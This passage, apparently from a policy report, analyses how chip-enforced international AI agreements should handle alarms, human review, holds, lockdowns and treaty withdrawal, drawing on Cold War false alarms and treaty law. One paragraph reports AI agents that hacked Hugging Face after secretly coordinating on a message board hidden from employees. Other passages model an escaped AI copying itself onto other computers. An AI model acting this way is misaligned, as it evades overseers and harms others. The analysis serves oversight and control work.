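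None of this would satisfy a government convinced that only a new frontier model could save it from defeat. A quota large enough for that government would also be large enough to restart the race, because every other party would have the same quota.

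## Who should check a trigger before it takes effect?

An emergency exception helps a government that knows it needs more computation, but not a laboratory whose chips stop because a log was corrupt. The obvious remedy for the laboratory's problem is to let people examine the alarm before the device acts on it. Much of the evidence for doing so comes from the Cold War, when computers reported nuclear attacks that were not happening.

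### False alarms of nuclear war

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet launch. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow fed the live display. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at two other command posts noticed the contradiction within a minute because they received sensor data directly. Brown wrote that an emergency conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off anyway, though the president was not aboard, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012).

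Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring on the whole. But the National Security Archive has since reported that, eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded an attack was under way. If that is right, some of the reviewers believed the display for longer than Brown's memo suggests.

The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the alarms for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message that gave the number of attacking missiles, normally zero. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles, then more eighteen seconds later.

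Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts had different numbers on their screens. It still took about half an hour to end the alert. The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause, and the crews started their engines again.

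The officers had little time, because a missile launched from Soviet territory would have arrived in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could have arrived sooner. During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and eventually reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The aide called again to cancel the warning one minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

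On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker, checking warnings from a new satellite system. The computer reported one American launch and then four more, and rated the alert's reliability "highest". Radar operators told Petrov they saw no missiles, but his instructions were to rely on the computer (BBC, *Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). He also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000), and he reported a malfunction. No rule limited how long he could think, but he wasn't sure he had been right until 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded. Forden and colleagues think the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected by high clouds for rocket flames.

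At least three levels of command above Petrov would also have assessed the warning, and Soviet forces probably would not have launched before warheads exploded on Soviet territory.

### How far to trust the reviewers

In each case people caught the error because they had information that did not come from the faulty part. In June 1980, the differences between the screens were a clue that a single shared display would have hidden. An AI agreement should give its reviewers their own sources of information, such as power readings or access to the building. If they had only the log that set off the alarm, they could do little more than confirm the alarm.

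The warning system also sorted alarms in stages, so very few reached senior officials. For January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. None reached the final stage, which would have included the president.

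This record has a serious gap: it contains no real attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data, but had no answer. They insisted that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war. However, GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

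Reviewers may also defer to the machine. Petrov believed his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid gave wrong advice, those students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Trained inspectors would probably do better, but they would also see many more alarms, and if fewer than one in twenty were real, they might get used to clearing them.

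A checker with a specific task is less likely to defer to the automated system. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data in most circumstances before alerting the crews. Previously, any sign of an attack had been enough to alert them.

Reviewers may also answer to the organisation they are reviewing. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards for dangerous models. The company's leadership can reject these recommendations, although a board committee oversees its decisions. An arrangement like this can catch honest mistakes, but a rival state would hardly accept it as a check on a suspected violation.

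Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the people who decide whether an attack is happening from those who respond to it. There is another reason to separate these jobs in an AI agreement. A state that can order a lockdown may gain from it if the chips belong to a competitor, so its officials should not also decide whether the alarm was real.

### A review ladder

Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines before anyone knew whether the warning was true. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent because the bombers would have had only minutes to escape a real attack, and starting the engines did not automatically send them on attack missions. The crews could also turn the engines off again. A chip could take a similarly reversible step by pausing suspicious work while people investigate.

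The pause must not destroy the work or let the owner continue it elsewhere. Developers already save copies of a model at regular intervals during training. When a pause begins, the guarantee processor could save one more copy, encrypt it and keep the key. It would also have to keep earlier copies encrypted, since otherwise a violator could load one onto hidden chips. The approved models in the baseline ruleset would keep running.

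The following steps show how an alarm could lead to a lockdown under an agreement. Nobody has tested such a procedure, and the time limits are invented for the example of a suspicious training run.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The device | Seconds | The hold begins |
| Automatic hold | The device | 14 days, covering the next three steps | The result of the joint decision applies |
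| Technical check | Neutral engineers with their own data | 3 days | Consultation begins without a finding |
| Consultation | The accused state and the other parties | 4 days | The panel decides on the evidence it has |
| Joint decision | A panel without the accused or the accuser | 7 days | The engineers' finding stands |
| Lockdown | The device, on the panel's signed order | Until a successful appeal | The chips stay locked |
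| Appeal and restart | A different panel | 30 days | The lockdown stands |

The lockdown has to be reversible for the appeal to have any effect, so the device could not blow the chip's fuses at this stage. Tamper sensors are an exception, because if someone is cutting into the enclosure to steal the keys, the device has to wipe them at once. Reviewers can only decide afterwards whether to supply new keys.

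Holds could be fairly cheap. The earlier example had 1,000 sites and 3.65 false alarms a year. If the engineers cleared each alarm within three days, the sites would together lose about 11 days of work a year, out of 365,000. At an assumed \$10 million per day for a large training cluster, that would cost about \$110 million. If each false alarm instead led directly to a lockdown costing \$1 billion, the lockdowns would cost \$3.65 billion a year.

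Holds would cause more disruption if someone set off alarms deliberately. A saboteur who caused ten three-day holds at the same laboratory would delay it by a month. The parties could limit the number of holds per site, but then a violator could set off harmless alarms at its own site until it had used up the limit. It would be safer to let the engineers suspend a type of alarm once they had traced it to a fault.

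### How long can a review last?

If the chips keep running during a review, a real violation keeps doing harm. A reasonable rule is that the review may last as long as the expected harm from waiting is smaller than the expected cost of a false trigger. Let $p$ be the probability that the violation is real, $H(t)$ the harm that a real violation does during a review of length $t$, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a mistaken lockdown. The review may continue while

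$$p\,H(t) < (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} .$$

This assumes the reviewers would recognise every false alarm. If they would recognise only half, the right-hand side is half as large, and they should get less time.

Take a training run with months to go, and suppose that a mistaken lockdown costs \$1 billion and a real violation does \$500 million of harm for each day it continues. If the alarm has a 5 percent chance of being real, the limit is

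$$t < \frac{0.95 \times 1{,}000}{0.05 \times 500} = 38 \text{ days}.$$

Now suppose an AI system may have escaped its developer's control and may be copying itself onto other computers. The harm starts at \$1 million and doubles every hour, so after $t$ hours it is $2^t$ million dollars. If a false trigger costs the same as before, the limit is a little over 14 hours. If the harm doubles every ten minutes instead, the limit is under two and a half hours.

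| Chance that the alarm is real | Training run | Harm doubles every hour | Harm doubles every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 days | 14.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 20% | 8 days | 12.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 50% | 2 days | 10.0 hours | 1.7 hours |

The time limit for reviewing the training run depends heavily on the strength of the evidence, so the panel should shorten the review if the engineers find something suspicious. For the escaped system, the limit depends almost entirely on how fast the system spreads. Even if a mistaken lockdown did ten times as much damage, the reviewers would get only 3.3 more hours at the hourly doubling rate. They also lose any time that passes before someone notices the escape.

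The figures for the training run may be too strict, because an unfinished model usually does little harm. If the owner can't copy the model out, most of the harm comes near the end of the run or later, so reviewers could take nearly until then to check the trigger.

A hold changes the calculation because it stops the harm at that site while the review continues. In the training example, letting the run continue has an expected cost of $0.05 \times 500 = 25$ million dollars a day. Holding it costs an innocent developer \$10 million a day, which is an expected cost of \$9.5 million. The hold is cheaper as long as the chance of a real violation is above about 2 percent. A lockdown needs much stronger evidence because a mistaken one costs far more.

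A hold at one site would not stop copies of an escaped system that were already running elsewhere. The device might have to pause every data centre the system could have reached, and holding all 1,000 sites for a day would cost \$10 billion at the same rate. The parties might let a device hold its own site automatically but require an official to extend the hold to others. An official would then have to be on duty at all hours, with authority to act before consulting a government.

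### If the reviewers can't agree

A panel of rival states will sometimes fail to reach a decision. If the default is that the chips stay off unless the panel clears them, an accuser can win by stalling. If the chips run unless the panel orders them off, stalling helps the accused.

Suppose that 100 alarms reach the panel and only five are real. The panel deadlocks on 30 percent of both the real and the false alarms, and decides the rest correctly. Keeping the chips off after a deadlock would leave an average of 28.5 innocent developers shut down, while letting them run would leave an average of 1.5 violators operating. Keeping the chips off is therefore better only if a missed violation does more than 19 times as much harm as a mistaken shutdown. This ratio is the same however often the panel deadlocks.

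The ratio changes once the engineers have checked the alarm. In the earlier example with two independent checks, 82 percent of the alarms that passed both were real. At that rate, keeping the chips off is better even if a missed violation does only about a quarter as much harm as a mistaken shutdown. Under the ladder, the engineers' finding therefore stands when the panel deadlocks. If they found nothing or could not finish, the run resumes. Both sides would then put pressure on the engineers, so the parties should appoint them before any dispute begins and make them hard to remove.

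An owner could also benefit by obstructing the engineers so that they can't finish the check. The agreement could treat a refusal to admit the engineers as confirmation of the alarm, but it would need an exception for real obstacles, such as a flood or a war.

### How treaty commissions handled suspicions

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance with their first nuclear arms agreements. It met in private and could act only when both sides agreed. The commission worked reasonably well for small problems. In 1976, for example, the Soviet Union acknowledged that it had missed a deadline for dismantling old missile launchers. The two governments set a new deadline, and the Soviet Union agreed not to begin sea trials of further replacement submarines until it had finished the dismantling.

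The commission was much less effective when the accused denied the violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help direct a missile defence. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The argument continued for years in the commission and in public. The Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the site in 1987 and stopped construction soon afterwards, but did not admit the violation until October 1989.

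Six years of argument did limited damage because the radar took years to build and never came into operation. A training run could finish long before such a commission reached a conclusion. Under the ladder, work would stop for up to two weeks whether or not the accused admitted anything.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much faster procedure, called a challenge inspection. Any member can demand that inspectors visit any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can block the inspection within 12 hours if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Blocking it takes 31 votes, three-quarters of the council's 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. Like snapback, the procedure goes ahead unless enough states vote to stop it.

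But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, although the United States repeatedly accused others of violations. A government that demands an inspection risks exposing its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, it looks foolish and the accused looks innocent. It may also face a demand in return. The United States weakened the procedure with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

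This suggests limiting automation to starting the review. A device could do that without any government having to accuse another, and people would still decide on the penalty. If every alarm led to a technical check, an inspection would also no longer amount to a public insult.

Inspectors working to the chemical weapons timetable may also arrive too late. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before they enter the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the disputed area. In five days a developer could copy a model and delete the records of its training. An automatic hold would preserve both the model and the evidence until the engineers arrived.

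### Alerts and halts in 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss the consultation step, though without any device or limit to enforce. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He described a communication channel, not a treaty, and the talks excluded export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week the two countries had agreed to set up a channel, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

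The agreement left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained either point, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without answers, the two governments could respond to an alert by arguing instead of investigating.

A channel for AI alerts would work better if engineers on both sides had to answer technical questions before diplomats defended their governments. The response to a nuclear false alarm in November 1979 shows why. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1976 on a format for urgent messages about nuclear incidents, which the National Security Archive later published. After newspapers reported the false alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".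 American officials replied that the letter was "inaccurate and unacceptable", although a State Department adviser had warned that such alarms were not rare and that complacency about them was disturbing. The Soviet government answered that it had raised a natural concern and had not wanted a quarrel.

The November understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi also favours human review, but only of military decisions that use AI. As Bessent describes it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), it would not require a person to approve the lockdown of a civilian data centre. A duty officer in Petrov's position would also be "involved" even if he passed on every alarm, so the word may mean little.

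In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, 2026), Shih, Song and other researchers from China and Western countries examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They treat verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure as complementary, but caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing. Concrete claims would help reviewers a great deal. Engineers might confirm within three days that a run used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but they could argue for months about whether it was "dangerous".

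The hold has a partial precedent inside one company. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The agents had worked together for months before the hack, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about.

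The power to halt the work was of little use in those months because nobody knew there was anything to stop. OpenAI had been closely monitoring only the work it considered riskiest. It has since expanded its monitoring, which now escalates possible problems automatically.

OpenAI could pause its own training without anyone else's consent. Under an international agreement, the owner might be the suspected violator, so the halt would have to come from outside, through an operating licence. For reviewers to be able to stop a run within an hour, the licence would have to expire at least every hour, and a two-hour network failure would then stop innocent work too by blocking renewal. The parties could use such short licences only for the few clusters where a problem could spread within hours, and use the slower ladder everywhere else.

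## How should a party be able to leave?

Human review can correct a mistaken shutdown, but it doesn't help a government that now thinks the whole agreement is a mistake. The government may have changed its mind because an outsider has caught up, or because the danger looks smaller than it did at signing. Most treaties that allow withdrawal have a clause that lets a party leave after a notice period. Without such a clause, general international law applies.

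### What the law allows

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, if the treaty doesn't mention leaving, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice.

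Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, calls Article 56 of the Vienna Convention an uneasy compromise. Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who prepared the rules, had proposed that certain treaties, including disarmament treaties, would continue indefinitely if they didn't mention withdrawal. An agreement to limit AI resembles disarmament, so negotiators who left out a withdrawal clause might create a treaty with no lawful way out. The United States has never ratified the Convention, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 56 also binds states that haven't.

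Under Article 62, a state may use a change in circumstances as grounds for leaving only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential reason for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. In *Exit Clauses*, Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note that legal scholars are divided over whether this rule works in practice.

The leading case concerns two dams on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989 after environmental protests, and in May 1992 it announced that the treaty would end six days later. It argued that communism had fallen, that the project no longer made economic sense, and that scientists now knew more about the damage it would do.

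In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected these arguments. The judges found that the project's purpose did not depend closely enough on either country's political system, and that lower profits had not radically changed Hungary's obligations. They also found that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since the treaty had clauses for adapting the project. They held that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases, and that the treaty was still in force even though both sides had broken it.

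Finke thinks Article 62 could apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. The Danube judgment makes that doubtful. Finke's own proposal and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues both plan for outsiders, so the parties could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen one. An outsider's success would also make keeping the limit worse for members without changing what the limit required of them, and Hungary's argument about profits failed for much the same reason. Governments that want to be able to leave should therefore include a right to withdraw in the treaty.

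### Supreme interests

Arms control treaties usually set out the right to withdraw in nearly identical words. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say what the events are. Most treaties outside arms control don't require reasons. But even in arms control, as Helfer points out, the departing state generally judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough.

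North Korea is the only country to have used Article X. It gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, shortly after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it was lifting the suspension and would be out of the treaty the next day. It counted the days that had passed in 1993 towards the three months' notice.

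Many parties do not recognise this withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea to be violating the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea did not give up its programme.

The Vienna Convention lets a state cancel its notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but a treaty should also specify whether the full notice period starts again if the state later decides to leave after all. If chips were counting down the notice period, engineers would have to settle this before the treaty took effect.

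The United States followed the procedure more closely when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Since 2014, the United States had accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. On 2 February 2019, the United States gave six months' notice and offered to stay if Russia destroyed the missiles. Russia did not, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

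The six-month notice period gave the two governments a last chance to negotiate but restrained them very little. Both had suspended their obligations in February, each blaming the other's violations, so they could work on new missiles during the notice period. Under a ruleset, a government could not suspend the limits on its own chips this way. The limits would apply until the notice period ended, although the government could use the time to build data centres and prepare training data.

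### How often states leave

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 and 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. That was more than lawyers had assumed. Only 191 of the 5,416 agreements concluded after 1945 had lost any member. Many withdrawals were routine, such as when a state replaced an old convention with a revised version.

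These figures exclude threats to leave and withdrawal notices that states later cancelled, such as North Korea's in 1993. They also exclude treaties between two states, which end when either state leaves. An AI agreement built around the United States and China would work much like a two-state treaty, even with a hundred other members, because neither would have much reason to stay without the other.

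Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 agreements. Sixty percent had a withdrawal clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Treaties that require notice usually set a period of twelve or six months.

Leaving out a withdrawal clause does not reliably keep states in. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies had earlier left the World Health Organization, although neither organisation's founding treaty provided for withdrawal. They rejoined within a few years. The organisations treated them as members who had temporarily stopped taking part, and the returning states often paid some of the dues they had missed. Helfer suggests that barring withdrawal may not be the best way to promote cooperation. An AI agreement might not recover so easily, because a state could train a forbidden model while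 outside the agreement and still have it after rejoining.

### When the chips stay behind

After the INF Treaty ended, nothing physically prevented the United States from testing a missile the treaty had banned. If a state left an automatically enforced AI agreement, however, its chips could keep enforcing the limits even though the state was no longer legally bound by them.

Suppose a state leaves an agreement under which chips need a new ruleset, signed by every approver, every three months. The law releases the state from any further obligation, but its chips will keep applying the old cap until their ruleset expires, then lock down if the remaining approvers refuse to sign a replacement. The state could then have less usable computing power than if it had stayed. Breaking the devices would no longer violate the agreement, but it would be just as hard as before, and other states might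 still retaliate.

Some investment treaties have a milder form of this problem. They protect existing foreign investments for another ten, fifteen or twenty years after a state withdraws. Huikuri and Shim (2025), in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, examine why states accept such different periods. The problem is milder because a government can still violate its remaining obligations and let investors sue, while the owner of a locked chip has to defeat the lock first.

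The approvers could sign a release for every party on the day they sign the treaty. Each chip would store its owner's release, which would take effect only after that country's government activated it and the full notice period passed. To prevent a secret departure, the chip could start counting the notice period only after receiving a signed receipt from one of several public registries. If the government changed its mind, the count would reset to zero.

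The other parties would also need a release. If one state gave notice on 1 January and another took a month to respond with its own, the first would be free a month earlier. The treaty could avoid this by letting every party leave on the same date as the first. Similarly, under the naval treaty of 1936, all parties gained the right to build larger cruisers as soon as one of them claimed it.

A stored release would also be an attractive target. Anyone who stole the activation key could start the countdown for a whole country's chips, so the countdown would need to be long enough for the government to notice and cancel it.

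### Leaving without the chips

Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach and make sure that a state that leaves can't use its chips. Article XV of their draft treaty sets no end date and includes the usual clause letting a state withdraw to protect its supreme interests, with twelve months' notice. During that year, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also send its larger clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to a place approved by the treaty's executive council, or make them permanently unusable. The threshold for clusters is low and covers any with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

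Even then, the other parties could sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort. Scher and colleagues say their conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They also list stricter options, such as kill switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

This right to withdraw is worth very little. A state that left because it needed a stronger model would lose the chips to train it and the ones that run its existing AI services. The terms might work for a small country that buys its chips abroad, but the United States or China seems very unlikely to dismantle its own chip industry in order to leave, especially since the council would at first consist of just those two governments. If China gave notice, it would need its main rival's agreement about where to send its chips.

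One of the draft's authors conceded in an online discussion that the team had no particular expertise in this area, and expressed little confidence in the withdrawal terms. The author argued that few states would want to leave, because members could buy AI chips and run existing models, while non-members might be cut off from chips or have their AI projects disrupted. This is plausible if world leaders are very worried about superintelligence, as the draft assumes, but a state is most likely to leave once it no longer shares that worry.

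### Four months' notice

Finke recommends a notice period of four months, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. A party that gave notice on the day an outsider began building one would therefore be free of the agreement by about the time the data centre opened.

If intelligence agencies noticed the site two months late, the outsider could train for two months before the party was free to respond. The party might still stay ahead, since it would already have data centres. Finke warns that construction may become faster, and that four months may be the wrong figure if the members can reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's data are longer than four months.

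Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. The reasons include the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which no party could leave before the end of 1936, and the controversy over later withdrawals from arms control treaties. The Washington treaty limited battleships for fourteen years, but Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to leave on the first permitted date.

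### Agreements with an end date

A sunset clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties extend it. In a 2005 study cited by Helfer, two-thirds of 146 treaties had a finite duration. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term. The two governments extended it once, for the five years the treaty allowed, and it has since expired.

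Finke proposes limits with a five-year sunset clause. During those five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The model is the ozone treaty of 1985, which mainly committed states to research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added binding limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would impose the limits first.

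The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. Finke considers several ways to test whether the world is ready, each with a weakness. A council of experts might judge the risks differently from the governments that appointed it. A condition based on an absence of AI accidents would give anyone who wanted to keep the limits a reason to cause an accident.

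The organisation could only propose conditions, which would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This default favours a state that wants the limits to end, because it can block both the conditions and the extension without having to give notice or name an extraordinary event. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the limits continue if governments can't agree, which favours the most worried state. The draft requires a review conference every three years but gives the conference no deadline.

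A fixed cap would also loosen over five years as methods improve, by a factor of 100,000 at Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain. Unless the parties lowered the cap along the way, it would lose most of its effect before the sunset clause ended it.

Finke also expects developers to prepare for the end date if they are confident that the agreement won't be renewed. They could fill new data centres with chips and start training on the first permitted day. Finke envisages raising the cap gradually, which would make that rush smaller. Engineers would have to program the chips to lift their restrictions at the final step, because a chip that treated the end of the treaty like any other expired ruleset would lock down when the treaty no longer bound its owner.

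### Commitments that run out

Binding commitments, which Petrie and colleagues describe, allow states to leave without asking anyone for a signature. A state that wants to leave simply stops renewing the limit on its own chips. If a commitment lasts $L$ months and its owner should renew it every $r$ months, a missed renewal gives the other parties a warning of

$$L - r \text{ months}.$$

A twelve-month commitment renewed every six months gives six months' warning before it ends. If the owner misses a renewal date by accident, it can correct the mistake at any time in those six months, and nothing stops working in the meantime.

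The weakness is that a party that renews may be bound for longer than one that leaves. Suppose all the parties are due to renew on 1 January. Those that renew are bound until the following January, while a state that doesn't renew is free on 1 July. Making each renewal take effect only if everyone else renewed would solve this, but Petrie and colleagues think chips would have difficulty enforcing that condition, so they propose that the parties take turns renewing.

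Staggered renewal extends this idea. Each state could divide its chips into six equal groups and renew one group a month, always for twelve months. If a rival stopped renewing in January, its chips would become free gradually, with one-sixth free in July, half by September and all by December. A loyal state would have renewed only its own January group and could then stop too, so the other five-sixths of its chips would become free on the same dates as the rival's.

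### One departure under three designs

Suppose a state decides on 1 January to leave, and the other parties have had no warning. The table compares twelve months' notice on Scher and colleagues' terms, four months' notice on Finke's terms, and an unstaggered twelve-month commitment that was due for renewal that day.

| Date | Twelve months' notice | Four months' notice | Binding commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
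| 1 January | The treaty's technical body receives the notice | The others receive the notice and the state's reasons | The others see that the renewal is missing |
| 1 May | The limit still applies, and inspectors are overseeing the removal of chips | The state may train above the limit | The limit still applies, and the state can still renew |
| 1 July | The limit still applies | A forbidden run may be two months old | The state's chips are free |
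| The next 1 January | The state is out but has no large clusters | A forbidden run may be eight months old | A forbidden run may be six months old |

Under all three designs, the other parties have some warning on the first day, but what they learn afterwards differs. With twelve months' notice, inspectors can count the chips as they leave. With four months' notice, the others hear the state's reasons, but from 1 May they may have to rely on satellites and spies. With a missed renewal, they know exactly when the chips will be free, but they would have to ask why the state wants to leave.

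The four-month column assumes that the chips release the state when its notice ends. If the chips run on a shared ruleset and the treaty does not provide for its release, the state will be legally free on 1 May but still unable to train.

No design reveals a decision that a government keeps secret. A state could decide in July to leave, spend six months buying electricity and hiring engineers, and give notice only in January. A binding commitment limits what the state can gain by preparing in secret. If it renewed on 1 July and decided to leave the next day, its chips would still be bound for almost a year.

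### How hard should it be to leave?

A right to leave attracts members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that it protects a state if circumstances change or other members leave, and that a long notice period protects the state from sudden opportunism by the others. But Helfer points out that if leaving is easy, states will do it whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient. Their partners expect this and put less effort into complying. If leaving is too hard, some states will never join, and others will violate the treaty when it becomes more burdensome.

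Richardson and Stähler (2019) reach a similar result with an economic model in *International agreements, economic sovereignty and exit*. In their model, the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, but ruling out exit completely is never the best policy.

Exit rights matter more under automatic enforcement, because a state with no lawful exit can free its chips only by defeating the device. The invented war scare described earlier shows how the length of notice affects a state's incentive to prepare for this. Staying bound cost the state \$2 billion a month in peacetime and \$20 billion a month during the ten-month crisis. Breaking out cost \$70 billion if engineers had secretly prepared a method. Suppose that the only cost of leaving lawfully is staying bound during the notice period. The last column gives the most the state would pay each year to have a secret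 method ready, if it puts the yearly chance of such a crisis at 5 percent.

| Notice period | Cost of leaving lawfully in the crisis | Yearly value of a secret method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | \$60 billion | Nothing |
| 4 months | \$80 billion | \$0.5 billion |
| 6 months | \$120 billion | \$2.5 billion |
| 12 months | The crisis ends first | \$6.5 billion |

With three months' notice, the state would leave lawfully and have no use for a secret method of breaking the device, but with twelve, the method would be as useful as if the treaty had no withdrawal clause. Some treaties restrict withdrawal further. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons keeps a state bound if it is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends. A similar rule in an AI agreement would prevent a government from leaving lawfully when it was most tempted to break the device.

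Three months' notice with no other cost would be a weak promise, though. In peacetime the state would lose \$6 billion while it waited to leave, compared with \$20 billion over ten months if it stayed. The parties could discourage this by charging for departure, perhaps through a deposit that the leaver forfeits. Let $N$ be the notice period in months and $E$ the charge in billions of dollars. The state stays in peacetime, and in the crisis leaves lawfully instead of breaking the device, if

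$$2N + E > 20 \quad \text{and} \quad 20N + E < 70 .$$

Both conditions can hold only if $N$ is below about 2.8. With two months' notice, any charge between \$16 billion and \$30 billion works, but with four months' notice no charge does. Waiting a month costs the state ten times as much in the crisis as in peacetime, while the charge is the same in both, so a charge deters casual departures without trapping a state in an emergency.

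Two months is little warning, but the other parties could demand more only if the device were harder to defeat. For four months' notice to work in this example, breaking out would have to cost the state more than \$92 billion. These figures don't include what the other parties lose when a member leaves. If a lead of a few months would be decisive, the other parties may prefer long notice and accept a greater risk that someone breaks the device.

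## Can a government bind its successors?

The examples about notice periods treated a state as a single decision-maker, but the government that signs an agreement has often lost office by the time a later one wants to leave. Most democracies let a new legislature repeal whatever an earlier one enacted. Lawyers express this as the maxim that one legislature may not bind its successors, and they call an attempt to do so legislative entrenchment. If a country's chips accept new rules only with foreign signatures, its next legislature could repeal the law behind the agreement without removing the limits on the chips.

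### The rule against entrenchment

In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) illustrate entrenchment with a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the requirement itself. The requirement has to cover its own repeal, since otherwise a simple majority could repeal it first and the ban afterwards. American courts would ignore the requirement and apply whichever law was passed later. In 1879, for example, the Supreme Court let Ohio move a county seat that an earlier statute had "permanently established" in Canfield.

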